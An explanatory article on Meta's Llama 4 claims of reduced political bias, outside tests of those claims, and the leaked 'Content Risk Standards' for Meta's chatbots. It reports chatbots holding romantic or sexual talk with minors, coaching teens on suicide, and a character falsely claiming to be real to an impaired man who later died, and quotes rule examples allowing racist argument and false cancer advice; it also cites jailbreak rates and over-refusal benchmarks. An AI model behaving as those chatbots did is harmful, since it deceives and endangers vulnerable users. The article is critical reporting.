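# Meta's Llama 4, its leaked chatbot rules and the dispute over the company's values

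## Background on Meta's AI products and how a company shapes a chatbot's answers

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops large language models (programs that learn to write from huge collections of text) and uses them to run chatbots. A dispute about the values Meta builds into these systems began in 2025, when critics cited two events as evidence of those values. In April, Meta released Llama 4 and said that leading language models had leaned left and that this one was more balanced. In August, the news agency Reuters reported on internal Meta rules that let the company's chatbots hold romantic conversations with children, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation the next day.

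Llama 4 is a model, though, and the rules governed chatbots. Meta makes both, but the company controls them to very different degrees.

### Llama, Meta AI and AI characters

Llama is a family of models whose weights Meta lets others download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, train it further, and build it into a product that Meta has never seen. Meta AI is the company's own assistant, available in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and a separate app. It ran on Llama in 2025, which is one reason people talk about the two as if they were the same. AI characters are chatbots with invented personalities, which Meta or its users create on Meta's platforms.

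As of late 2026, Meta AI runs on Muse Spark and not on Llama. Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model in the series that succeeds Llama, in April 2026, after nine months spent rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). The first version was not available for download, according to UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replaces LLama 4 On Its Smart Glasses*. In July, Meta moved its assistant to an updated version, which Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes. Meta also has a personal agent, also called Muse, that can send email or book travel for its user. A larger model will soon power parts of that agent, for subscribers first, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

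Meta has since gone back to downloadable models as well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced one in October with 816 billion parameters (weights) and pointed developers to tools for training it further. Meta gave this version extra safety training because its weights are open. A downloaded model comes without the controls that Meta can put around its own assistant.

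For these reasons, a 2025 test of Llama 4 is weak evidence about Meta AI in late 2026.

### Where a company's choices enter

When a user asks a chatbot whether voters should have to show photo identification, the company that made the chatbot has already influenced the answer several times. The question is partly factual (how common voter impersonation is, how many citizens lack the documents) and partly about values (how to weigh security against access to voting).

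**Training data.** Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, told Axios that developers decide which texts to include and how much weight to give each source (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). If the collection holds more columns against identification laws than for them, the model will learn to make the arguments against them more fluently, even if nobody intends this. Axios notes that the major developers have all scraped most of the open internet, and much of that text is in American English, so models tend towards the perspectives common in it.

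Meta disclosed the broad categories of Llama 4's training data: publicly available data, licensed data, and material from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. The larger of the two data sets contained about 40 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scored the company's disclosures item by item. It gave Meta no credit on filtering methods, languages or the mix of subjects, because Meta had disclosed none of them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Meta gave political sources more or less weight.

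**Post-training on human judgements.** A model fresh from bulk text continues documents; it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. In the best-known method for changing that, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model that assigns each answer a score $r$, so that the scores predict the picks:

$$P(\text{judges prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

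Judges are equally likely to choose either answer when the scores are equal, and they choose answer A about 73% of the time when it scores one point higher. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for answering too differently from how it did before this training.

If 73 judges in 100 prefer an answer that lays out both sides of the voter identification debate to one that takes a position, the trained chatbot may lay out both sides almost every time, rather than in 73% of cases, because training always pushes towards the higher-scoring answer. Apart from anecdotes, Srivastav said, "little public knowledge exists about what goes into post-training these models".

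Companies give written guidelines to the people who compare a chatbot's answers, so their choices reflect more than personal taste. One guideline might call for giving supporters and opponents of voter identification laws equal space, while another might call for presenting the research on turnout before the arguments. Both sound fair, but they reward different answers. Meta's Content Risk Standards, the internal document behind the Reuters story, are an example of such guidelines. They defined which chatbot outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Companies rarely publish such material. Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for the instructions it gives to the people who write or label training data for Llama 4, because Meta had published none.

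The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (the technical description that accompanies a release) suggests a system prompt for developers that includes an instruction not to refuse political prompts. The model should then answer a question about voter identification, whereas an instruction such as "do not discuss elections" would make the same model politely refuse.

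System prompts are a crude way to shape a chatbot's answers. According to Axios, when Meta and Google used them to counteract bias in their image generators, the results included Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. System prompts are also the stage that outsiders can inspect most easily, because users can often trick a chatbot into revealing them, and they can contain instructions that nobody could learn from the model's weights. Researchers who examined the Muse agent's internal instructions in 2026 found directions to build a page on each person in the user's life, including ways to strengthen the relationship, and to update it hourly, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED.

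**Product limits.** Some controls sit outside the model. Filters can block a question or an answer, and age checks can keep some users out. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse is for people aged 18 and over and launched only in the United States. An age limit works only as well as the company can identify who is using the product. For political questions, the clearest example comes from Google, which in 2024 restricted its Gemini chatbot from answering queries about elections and sent users to its search engine instead. Such a restriction could block the voter identification question however balanced the underlying model was.

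In its own testing, Meta distinguishes these layers and reports results for up to three configurations of Muse Spark 1.1: the model without outside guardrails, the deployed system with its safeguards, and a "helpful-only" variant that never went through refusal training. Anyone asking how "Meta's AI" answers a political question first has to specify which configuration they mean.

### Statement, rule and behaviour

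People in this dispute often confuse what a company says it wants, what its rules permit, and what its models do. Meta says it wants Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Its Content Risk Standards set out what its chatbots are permitted to say, while transcripts and test scores are evidence of how the models behave.

None of these can stand in for another. A rule that permits romantic talk with a child shows that somebody at the company found such an answer acceptable, but not how often the chatbots gave one. A prohibition doesn't guarantee that the model complies, either. When Meta tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules, they succeeded 25.2% of the time against Muse Spark 1.0 and 0.5% of the time against version 1.1. The successful attacks don't show that Meta wanted the older model to produce content its policy disallows.

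Meta's internal rules are probably better evidence of its values than its public statements or its models' behaviour. Staff write internal rules for other staff to follow, whereas a company writes public statements for an audience, and a model's behaviour is partly intended and partly accidental. Behaviour matters most for questions about what happens to users, and a rulebook is only indirect evidence of behaviour.

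### Why people compare the companies

Part of the reason is scale, since Meta says that Muse Spark and the new Meta AI are reaching billions of people across its apps. A chatbot inside a messaging app also answers each person privately, and few users will put the same question to a rival, whereas readers of a slanted newspaper can see its competitors on the same newsstand.

Models from different companies also behave differently on identical tests. OR-Bench measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. In Meta's results, the rate was 4.8% for Muse Spark 1.1, 6.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 3.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are modest, but they were much larger on a test of "agentic misalignment", which places a model in an invented workplace where it could do harm to reach a goal. Lower scores are safer on this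 test, and Gemini scored 52.6, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 and the other two scored zero.

Muse Spark 1.0, which Meta released only three months before version 1.1, scored 47.7 on the same test. The gap between the two versions was almost as large as the gap between the best and worst companies, so scores like these are not a reliable guide to a company's values. Any claim about how Meta's models differ from others needs to specify a version and a date.

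The companies' pretraining data is also much alike, if they all scraped most of the same internet. Deliberate differences between their chatbots are therefore more likely to come from post-training and later stages, where a written statement of what the company intended would help an outsider most.

### What the companies publish about intended behaviour

OpenAI issued the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI describes it as an evolving document that covers both background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts as the company learns from use. Under the spec, the assistant should by default take an objective point of view on contested subjects, describing the significant positions fairly and giving weight to evidence.

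Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as a description of the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude, and puts more weight on explaining its reasons. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always follow it. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself. A user who asked either company's chatbot about voter identification could compare the answer with a published standard.

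Meta's main publications in this area are a note in the Llama 4 launch material, which was its public account of political intent for that model, and long evaluation reports for Muse Spark. The April 2026 report has sections on honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and what Meta calls "Cultural and Pluralistic Alignment". The July report refers to a "behavior specification" and measures how well the model follows a list of behavioural principles, including when two of them conflict. Meta also mentions a content safety policy that defines disallowed categories, refusals and acceptable partial answers.

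This is much more than Meta offered in 2025, and it covers measured behaviour in detail. But an evaluation report mostly describes what a finished model did. The Model Spec and the constitution describe what the developers intended, so a reader can tell when an answer fails the company's own standards.

Outsiders still find Meta's disclosures about training data hard to use. *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, rated the public summary of the model's training data 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 out of 100 for usefulness.

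### The political setting in 2025

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced changes to the company's content moderation. Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. It would also lift restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and focus its automated filters on illegal content and severe violations. Zuckerberg presented the changes as a return to free expression after years of excessive censorship.

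These rules covered what people post, not what chatbots answer. Meta trains its models on public posts, but those written under the new rules came too late for most of Llama 4's training, since its model card gives a knowledge cutoff of August 2024. The January changes are relevant to Llama 4, if at all, as a sign of what Meta's leadership wanted that year.

On 23 January Trump signed an executive order on AI policy that called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. Critics quoted by Axios saw Meta's statement about left-leaning models as an overture to the new administration.

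The order that people usually connect with this subject, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", came on 23 July, more than three months after Llama 4, so Meta can't have written the April statement to comply with it. Meta may have had the January order in mind, but the dates alone don't show whether it did. The July order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not regulate the chatbots that Meta offers to the public. A vendor can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing, for instance, a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

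## Meta's claim that Llama 4 is less politically biased, and the tests of it

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that launched the model, is mostly about size, speed and benchmark scores. In a short passage near the end, Meta wrote that all leading large language models "have had issues with bias" and, in particular, "historically have leaned left" on contested political and social questions. It attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet". Meta wanted "to remove bias from our AI models" and to have Llama "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others.

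Meta supported this claim with three measurements comparing Llama 4 with its predecessor, Llama 3.3. One also compared Llama 4 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| What Meta measured | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on debated political and social topics | 7% | below 2% |
| Unequal refusals on debated questions | not published | below 1% |
| Answers with "strong political lean" | not published | half Llama 3.3's rate, comparable to Grok's |

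An unequal refusal is presumably one where the model helps one side of an issue but not the other. For example, it might write the case for stricter gun laws but decline to write the case against them. Meta didn't define the term. It also didn't publish the questions or say how many there were, whether people or a model judged the answers, or which version of Grok it used.

The figure for political lean is the hardest to use, because Meta gave it only as half of Llama 3.3's rate, which it didn't publish. If the old rate was 40%, Llama 4 still leans strongly in 20% of its answers, but if it was 4%, the new rate is 2% and the problem was small to begin with. Meta also didn't define "strong" or say which way the remaining answers lean.

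### What refusal rates miss

A model can score well on both refusal measures and still argue one side better. Suppose testers choose 100 topics and ask three models for a persuasive essay on each side, which makes 200 requests per model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Every model refuses both essays on one topic and writes the other 198. Each therefore has a refusal rate of 1% and no unequal refusals, comfortably inside Meta's published figures. A judge then compares the two essays on each of the 99 remaining topics:

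| Invented model | Left's essay better | Right's essay better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 topics | 0 topics | 59 topics |
| B | 20 topics | 20 topics | 59 topics |
| C | 0 topics | 0 topics | 99 topics |

The refusal measures don't distinguish between these models. A test that counts well-matched pairs gives A and B the same score, about 60%, although only A favours a side overall. The average lean is zero for both B and C, although B serves one side badly on 40 topics.

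In a Washington Post test of six chatbots in 2026, Grok answered 40% of the questions with only a left-leaning argument, 33% with only a right-leaning one, and 27% with a more balanced answer, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Google's Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time. Mediaite called both chatbots balanced, but a user who asked a single question would usually get one side from Grok and both sides from Gemini.

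OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts political refusals as one of five kinds of bias. Another is asymmetric coverage, where an answer stresses one legitimate viewpoint and omits others even though the user didn't ask for a one-sided account. Meta's measure of political lean may have captured some of this, but nobody outside the company can check.

### The suggested system prompt

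The system prompt in the model card, Meta's *Llama 4*, describes the model as a companionable conversationalist who can write in whatever voice or perspective the user wants. The model should never lecture people "to be nicer or more inclusive", and it needn't be respectful when a user asks for something rude. It should also avoid phrases that imply moral superiority, such as "it's unethical to". Instructions near the end tell the model not to refuse political prompts and remind it that it can help users express their opinions. Meta presents the system prompt as a template for developers to customise, and as a remedy for false refusals and "preachy" language.

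Most of these instructions concern the model's manner. A model could follow all of them and still write a better essay for one party than for the other, because none requires it to treat the two alike. The line about inclusiveness is somewhat political, since conservatives complain about that kind of lecture more than liberals do and the prompt has no matching line about, for example, patriotism or traditional families. But it is weak evidence of a push to the right, because people across the political spectrum dislike being lectured by a chatbot and any developer can delete the line.

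### The critics

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that Meta's move was "a pretty blatant ideological play" aimed at the Trump administration. This criticism concerns Meta's motive, and Meta could have been right that its models leaned left even if it wanted to please the administration.

A later appointment gave Hanna's reading some support. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because Meta AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When they settled in August, Meta took him on as an adviser on ideological and political bias. A well-known partisan is an odd choice for a company that wants to be seen as neutral. But Starbuck can't have influenced Llama 4, which was already out, and his complaint concerned a false statement of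 fact rather than slanted arguments. The appointment also came out of a lawsuit, so it's hard to know how much it reflects Meta's own preferences.

Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called refusals "an important part of building a model" and didn't see why Meta would advertise having fewer. Whether he is right depends on which refusals disappeared, and Meta gave no breakdown. The refusal rate falls when a model becomes willing to explain the case against abortion, which is an improvement, but it also falls when a model becomes willing to write abuse about immigrants, which makes the model worse.

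GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, made the most concrete complaint. In its tests that April, Llama 4 listed conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, among approaches that "some individuals explore", according to Gay Sonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025). The model also recommended several providers, with a caveat that the practice was controversial. GLAAD told Axios that such "both-sidesism" equates junk science with established research, and pointed out that all the major medical and psychological organisations have condemned the practice.

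These examples show that Llama 4 could give such an answer, but not how often it did or whether Llama 3.3 would have answered differently, so they can't establish that the effort to reduce bias was the cause. They do expose a gap in Meta's stated goal. Conversion therapy is a "contentious issue" because people argue about it, but most of the evidence indicates that it harms people. Anthropic's guidance for Claude asks for factual accuracy, and for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, a condition that Meta's statement doesn't include.

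404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* objected to Meta's priorities because the company's passage on bias mentions none of the large body of research showing that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality.

### The case for Meta's aim

Meta was right that people see a left lean in these models, and Democrats see it too. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, raters perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

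The researchers also found that prompting a model to take a neutral stance could reduce the slant. Raters considered the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and acknowledged that states remain divided. It's hard to object to a company wanting its chatbot's answers to be more like the Google model's.

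Hall acknowledges that perceived slant is an imperfect measure, since an accurate answer can look biased to people who dislike it. But quizzes give similar results, including outside the United States. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave popular models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election, and the models' answers placed them at or to the left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

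The Stanford results make Grok look like a strange comparison for Meta to choose. Raters from both parties perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning of the eight companies' models, after OpenAI's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. If Meta wanted to show that Llama 4 was balanced, Gemini would have been a better comparison. Grok's advantage was its reputation as the "anti-woke" chatbot, so conservatives could learn more from the comparison about Meta's intentions than about Llama's answers.

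### Whether training data explains the lean

Meta blamed the leftward lean of language models on text from the internet. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, blames alignment, the effort to make models helpful, harmless and honest. He argues that the lean appears during post-training and isn't simply absorbed from the web. Training for harmlessness, he says, teaches a model to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are largely progressive concerns. Developers' guidelines also leave out values that conservatives weigh more heavily, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Training for honesty teaches the model to follow expert consensus on subjects like climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. Hagendorff cites research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean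 further left.

Some evidence supports his view of where the lean comes from. In 2023, researchers at three universities found that an early Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models they tested and ChatGPT the most left-leaning, according to Axios. The first Llama was a raw text model, without the post-training that had turned OpenAI's model into an assistant. The differences between companies also count against Meta's explanation. The companies all scraped much the same web, yet the Stanford raters perceived a slant in OpenAI's models four times as strong as in Google's.

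Training data probably still contributes to a model's political lean. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points to the large share of training text from Reddit, whose users lean left. Most likely, web text gives a model some lean, and post-training determines how much of it shows in the model's answers.

Hagendorff goes further and argues, much less convincingly, that a harmless, honest model must lean left, so researchers shouldn't treat the lean as a defect. Google also trains its models to avoid harm and falsehood, but Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases in the Washington Post's test, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Many political disputes also don't depend on harm or scientific fact in the way his argument requires. Two people can accept every finding about school vouchers and still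 disagree about how much choice parents should have.

Outsiders could test Meta's explanation because the company released versions of Llama 4 from before and after post-training. If the raw version shows little lean on a set of political texts and the finished one shows a lot, the internet isn't the main source of the lean. That would matter for the dispute over Meta's values, because a lean from post-training results from the company's own choices, including those it made for Llama 3.

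### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reported a test of something close to what Meta claimed to have achieved. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair covered the same subject from opposing political sides, and the tasks ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would receive a low score.

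Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released, scored 66%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, Anthropic's own two models 94% and 95%, Grok 4 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. Meta had called Llama 4 comparable to Grok, but it scored 30 points lower than Grok 4, which is newer than whichever Grok Meta tested in April. Llama 4 did about as well as Grok 4 on a separate measure, acknowledging opposing views within an answer (31% against 34%), so its low score probably doesn't come from a lack of caveats.

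Anthropic competes with Meta, and it trains Claude towards the kind of even-handedness that it chose to measure. Anthropic also had a political reason to look neutral, because AI companies faced the administration's new procurement rules and public complaints about bias (Fortune, 2025). However, two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude, and Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test.

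Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade answers to a sample of 250 prompts, and the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its even-handedness results differed most from those of Claude, the original grader, on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds. Claude's standard seems better here, since a user who asks for an argument and gets only a remark about complexity has been helped less. But the 66% depends partly on how strictly the grader reads the instructions.

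The score also doesn't show which side gets the worse answers. Like the invented models A and B, a chatbot that consistently gives conservatives worse answers and one that does so to each side equally often can both get 66%. The mismatches may not have a political cause. Llama 4 was several months older than most of its competitors in the test, and a weaker model whose essays vary in quality will produce many mismatched pairs. Anyone with Anthropic's data could check whether one side usually gets the worse answer.

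Llama 4 also refused 9% of requests in Anthropic's test, the highest rate of any model tested. Meta had reported a rate below 2%. Anthropic ran Llama 4 with its system prompt, and the one Meta suggests includes an instruction not to refuse political prompts. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic asked for essays and jokes as well as answers, and Meta never published its questions. But Meta's figure evidently doesn't apply to political requests in general.

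### Quizzes, and requests to criticise governments

Brookings tested whether chatbots had moved right under the Trump administration. Its researchers gave seven of them, including Llama, the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, both designed for people. They asked each question three times, pressed a chatbot up to five times if it wouldn't choose an answer, and compared the results with a 2024 study that used the same wording. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left, with no meaningful shift except in Grok. Grok moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz.

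This is decent evidence against the fear that Meta had turned Llama into a conservative chatbot, but weaker evidence against Meta's claim of reduced bias. Quizzes force a model to pick a position, while Meta had promised a model that would lay out both sides. Llama 4 could do that well in ordinary use and still choose left-leaning answers when forced to pick.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* looked at political requests beyond American party politics. Meta created and funds the board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. In March 2026 the board gave ten models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places, five of which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests for protest flyers and critical poems about those five places, and none about the other five, which included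 the United States. It refused all five flyers requested against Xi Jinping but wrote every one requested against Donald Trump.

The American result fits Meta's low refusal figure. The gap between the two groups is the kind of unequal treatment Meta said it had nearly eliminated. But the gap has little to do with left and right, and Meta's questions may not have covered foreign governments. Llama 4 was also not unusual. Across all ten models, refusal rates averaged 14% and 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a wider gap than Llama 4.

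When the board demanded a yes-or-no opinion, for instance on whether there were good reasons to support a leader, Llama 4 almost never refused, whereas Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were reluctant to answer. Meta had promised in April that its model would refuse less and wouldn't favour some views over others, but a model can't do both when a user insists on a verdict.

### Meta's newer models

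There is little public evidence on whether Muse Spark, which replaced Llama in Meta AI in April 2026, is politically biased. The Washington Post tested six chatbots, but not Meta's. A report published that April by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, found centre-left framing in Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to Political Bytes' *The AI You Use Everyday Is Biased* (2026). Because Meta AI switched models the same month, it is unclear whether the institute tested Llama or Muse Spark.

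Meta promised in 2025 to keep reducing the rate of answers with a strong political lean, but neither its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* nor the July report on version 1.1 lists a test of political lean among its evaluations. In the closest test, from the first report, the model had to predict which of several answers a particular person would prefer, given the person's country, age, gender, education and nine earlier choices. Muse Spark was right about 40% of the time in each of five countries, against 25% for random guessing, and was somewhat behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This test measures how well a model can adapt to its users, so a chatbot that told conservatives and liberals what each group likes to hear could do very well on it.

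## The leaked rules for Meta's chatbots and Meta's reply

Meta never published the questions or grading rules behind its claims about Llama 4. Four months after it made those claims, a leak showed in much more detail how the company judged its chatbots' answers on other subjects. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News reproduced the article as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rulebook ran to more than 200 pages and covered Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

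### How the rules worked

Staff and contractors used the standards when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. The document labeled sample outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, sometimes with an example of each for the same request. For instance, if a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the document listed the picture the user presumably wanted as unacceptable and a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish as acceptable.

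According to the document, its standards didn't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs. An "acceptable" answer was therefore one that Meta would tolerate, but not necessarily one it wanted its chatbots to give.

The distinction between allowing a reply and recommending it may matter less in training than it seems to. Suppose a contractor compares two replies to a flirtatious teenager, one that changes the subject and one that flirts back. If the rules allow both, the contractor has no safety reason to mark down the second and may prefer it because it's livelier. Training would then push the chatbot towards flirting, even though no rule recommended it. Reuters didn't report how contractors handled such pairs, so it's unclear whether this happened.

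### Romantic talk with children

The rule that caused the outcry allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. A chatbot could also describe a child as attractive, and one of the approved examples concerned an eight-year-old. Other approved examples were lines of romantic role play with a minor that involved physical intimacy, according to *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a companion report by the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz (2025). However, the standards barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms that indicated the child was sexually desirable.

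Meta's chatbots were open to users aged 13 and over, so this limit protected children who weren't supposed to be using them. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, pointed out the mismatch in a letter to Zuckerberg (Markey (2025)). A company can reasonably write rules for such children anyway, because some lie about their age. But if a user turns out to be eight, the chatbot should obviously stop any romantic talk at once.

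Reuters quoted no equivalent limit for users aged 13 to 17, the minors Meta did admit. The full document may contain one.

### Race, false claims and violence

The other permissions followed a similar pattern, in which a broad prohibition came with a fairly generous exception.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Dehumanising language, such as comparing people to monkeys |
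| False claims | An article alleging that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if it acknowledges that the claim is untrue | The same article without that acknowledgement |
| Health | A statement that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals | Definitive medical advice, with wording such as "I recommend" |
| Violent images | An adult, even an elderly one, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

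The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that this exception did not extend to dehumanising language. The distinction is thin, since a paragraph arguing that one race is less intelligent than another can do plenty of harm without comparing anyone to an animal.

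The health rules allowed a chatbot to give a cancer patient false information as long as it didn't phrase it as a recommendation. This was allowed because, according to the document, there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate", though chats did begin with a warning about possible errors. Such rules seem meant more to limit Meta's legal exposure than to keep users from being misled, but Reuters didn't report the drafters' reasons.

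Horwitz also found that the rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta, did both with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had weakened after a stroke. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him that it was real, and gave him an address in New York. The transcript, about a thousand words long, shows that he never asked for romantic role play. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York, and he died three days later.

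### How the chatbots behaved with teenagers

After learning of concerns among Meta's staff, the Wall Street Journal tested Meta AI and user-created chatbots in April 2025, well before the leak. Both kinds of chatbot held sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. In one test, Meta AI used the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a sexual scenario with a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl, according to Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*.

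Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things sexual* that Meta's contracts with the actors restricted such uses of their voices. The Journal also found sexual descriptions of children that would have broken even the leaked limit for under-13s. So Meta's chatbots broke limits the company had set, as well as doing things it had allowed.

Meta didn't deny the behaviour but called the Journal's testing "manufactured". That's a fair objection to claims about how often this happens, because reporters who steer a chatbot towards sex show only that it can be led into sexual talk. But it's a poor defence of a product open to 13-year-olds, who can steer a chatbot as well as a reporter can. Some of Meta's characters didn't need steering. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters,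 which routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless he firmly turned them down.

The Washington Post reported that Meta's chatbots had also coached teenage accounts on suicide, and that one had planned a joint suicide and brought the plan up again in later conversations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*.

### Meta's reply

After Reuters asked about the document in early August, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

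In a fuller explanation to other outlets, a Meta spokesperson said that teams working through hypothetical scenarios had written "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" alongside the policies, as quoted in the BBC's *Meta investigated over AI having 'sensual' chats with children*. By this account, the policy was sound but someone had attached bad examples to it. Stone did not explain who had added them or how long they had been there, according to Peters's article for The Verge, *Meta's AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*.

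Meta had no comment on the examples about race, the British royal or violence. Stone said that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised, and the provisions on false information and on romantic role play with adults also remained in place. Meta's claim of error therefore covers only the passages about children, since the company knew about the other reported rules and kept them. It declined to share the updated document.

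The recorded approvals are the main problem for Meta's explanation. They don't prove that the chief ethicist read the example about the eight-year-old, since people sign off on long documents without reading every page. But the central passage was worded as a general permission, which is hard to mistake for a note about a hypothetical case. The caveat about "ideal" outputs supports the view that Meta never wanted chatbots to romance children, but it does little to answer the criticism that Meta had tolerated it.

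Two weeks later, Meta's account had changed somewhat. When it announced new safeguards for teenagers, the company acknowledged that it had allowed its chatbots to discuss romance, self-harm and disordered eating with them, according to MediaPost. Spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. These admissions are hard to reconcile with a policy that had always prohibited such talk, at least for romantic conversations that weren't explicitly sexual.

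### Engagement and child safety

Many critics concluded that Meta had put engagement, the time and attention users give a product, ahead of children's safety. Current and former employees who worked on the chatbots told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two people said that in 2024 Zuckerberg had scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser guardrails, such as exempting romantic role play from the ban on explicit content.

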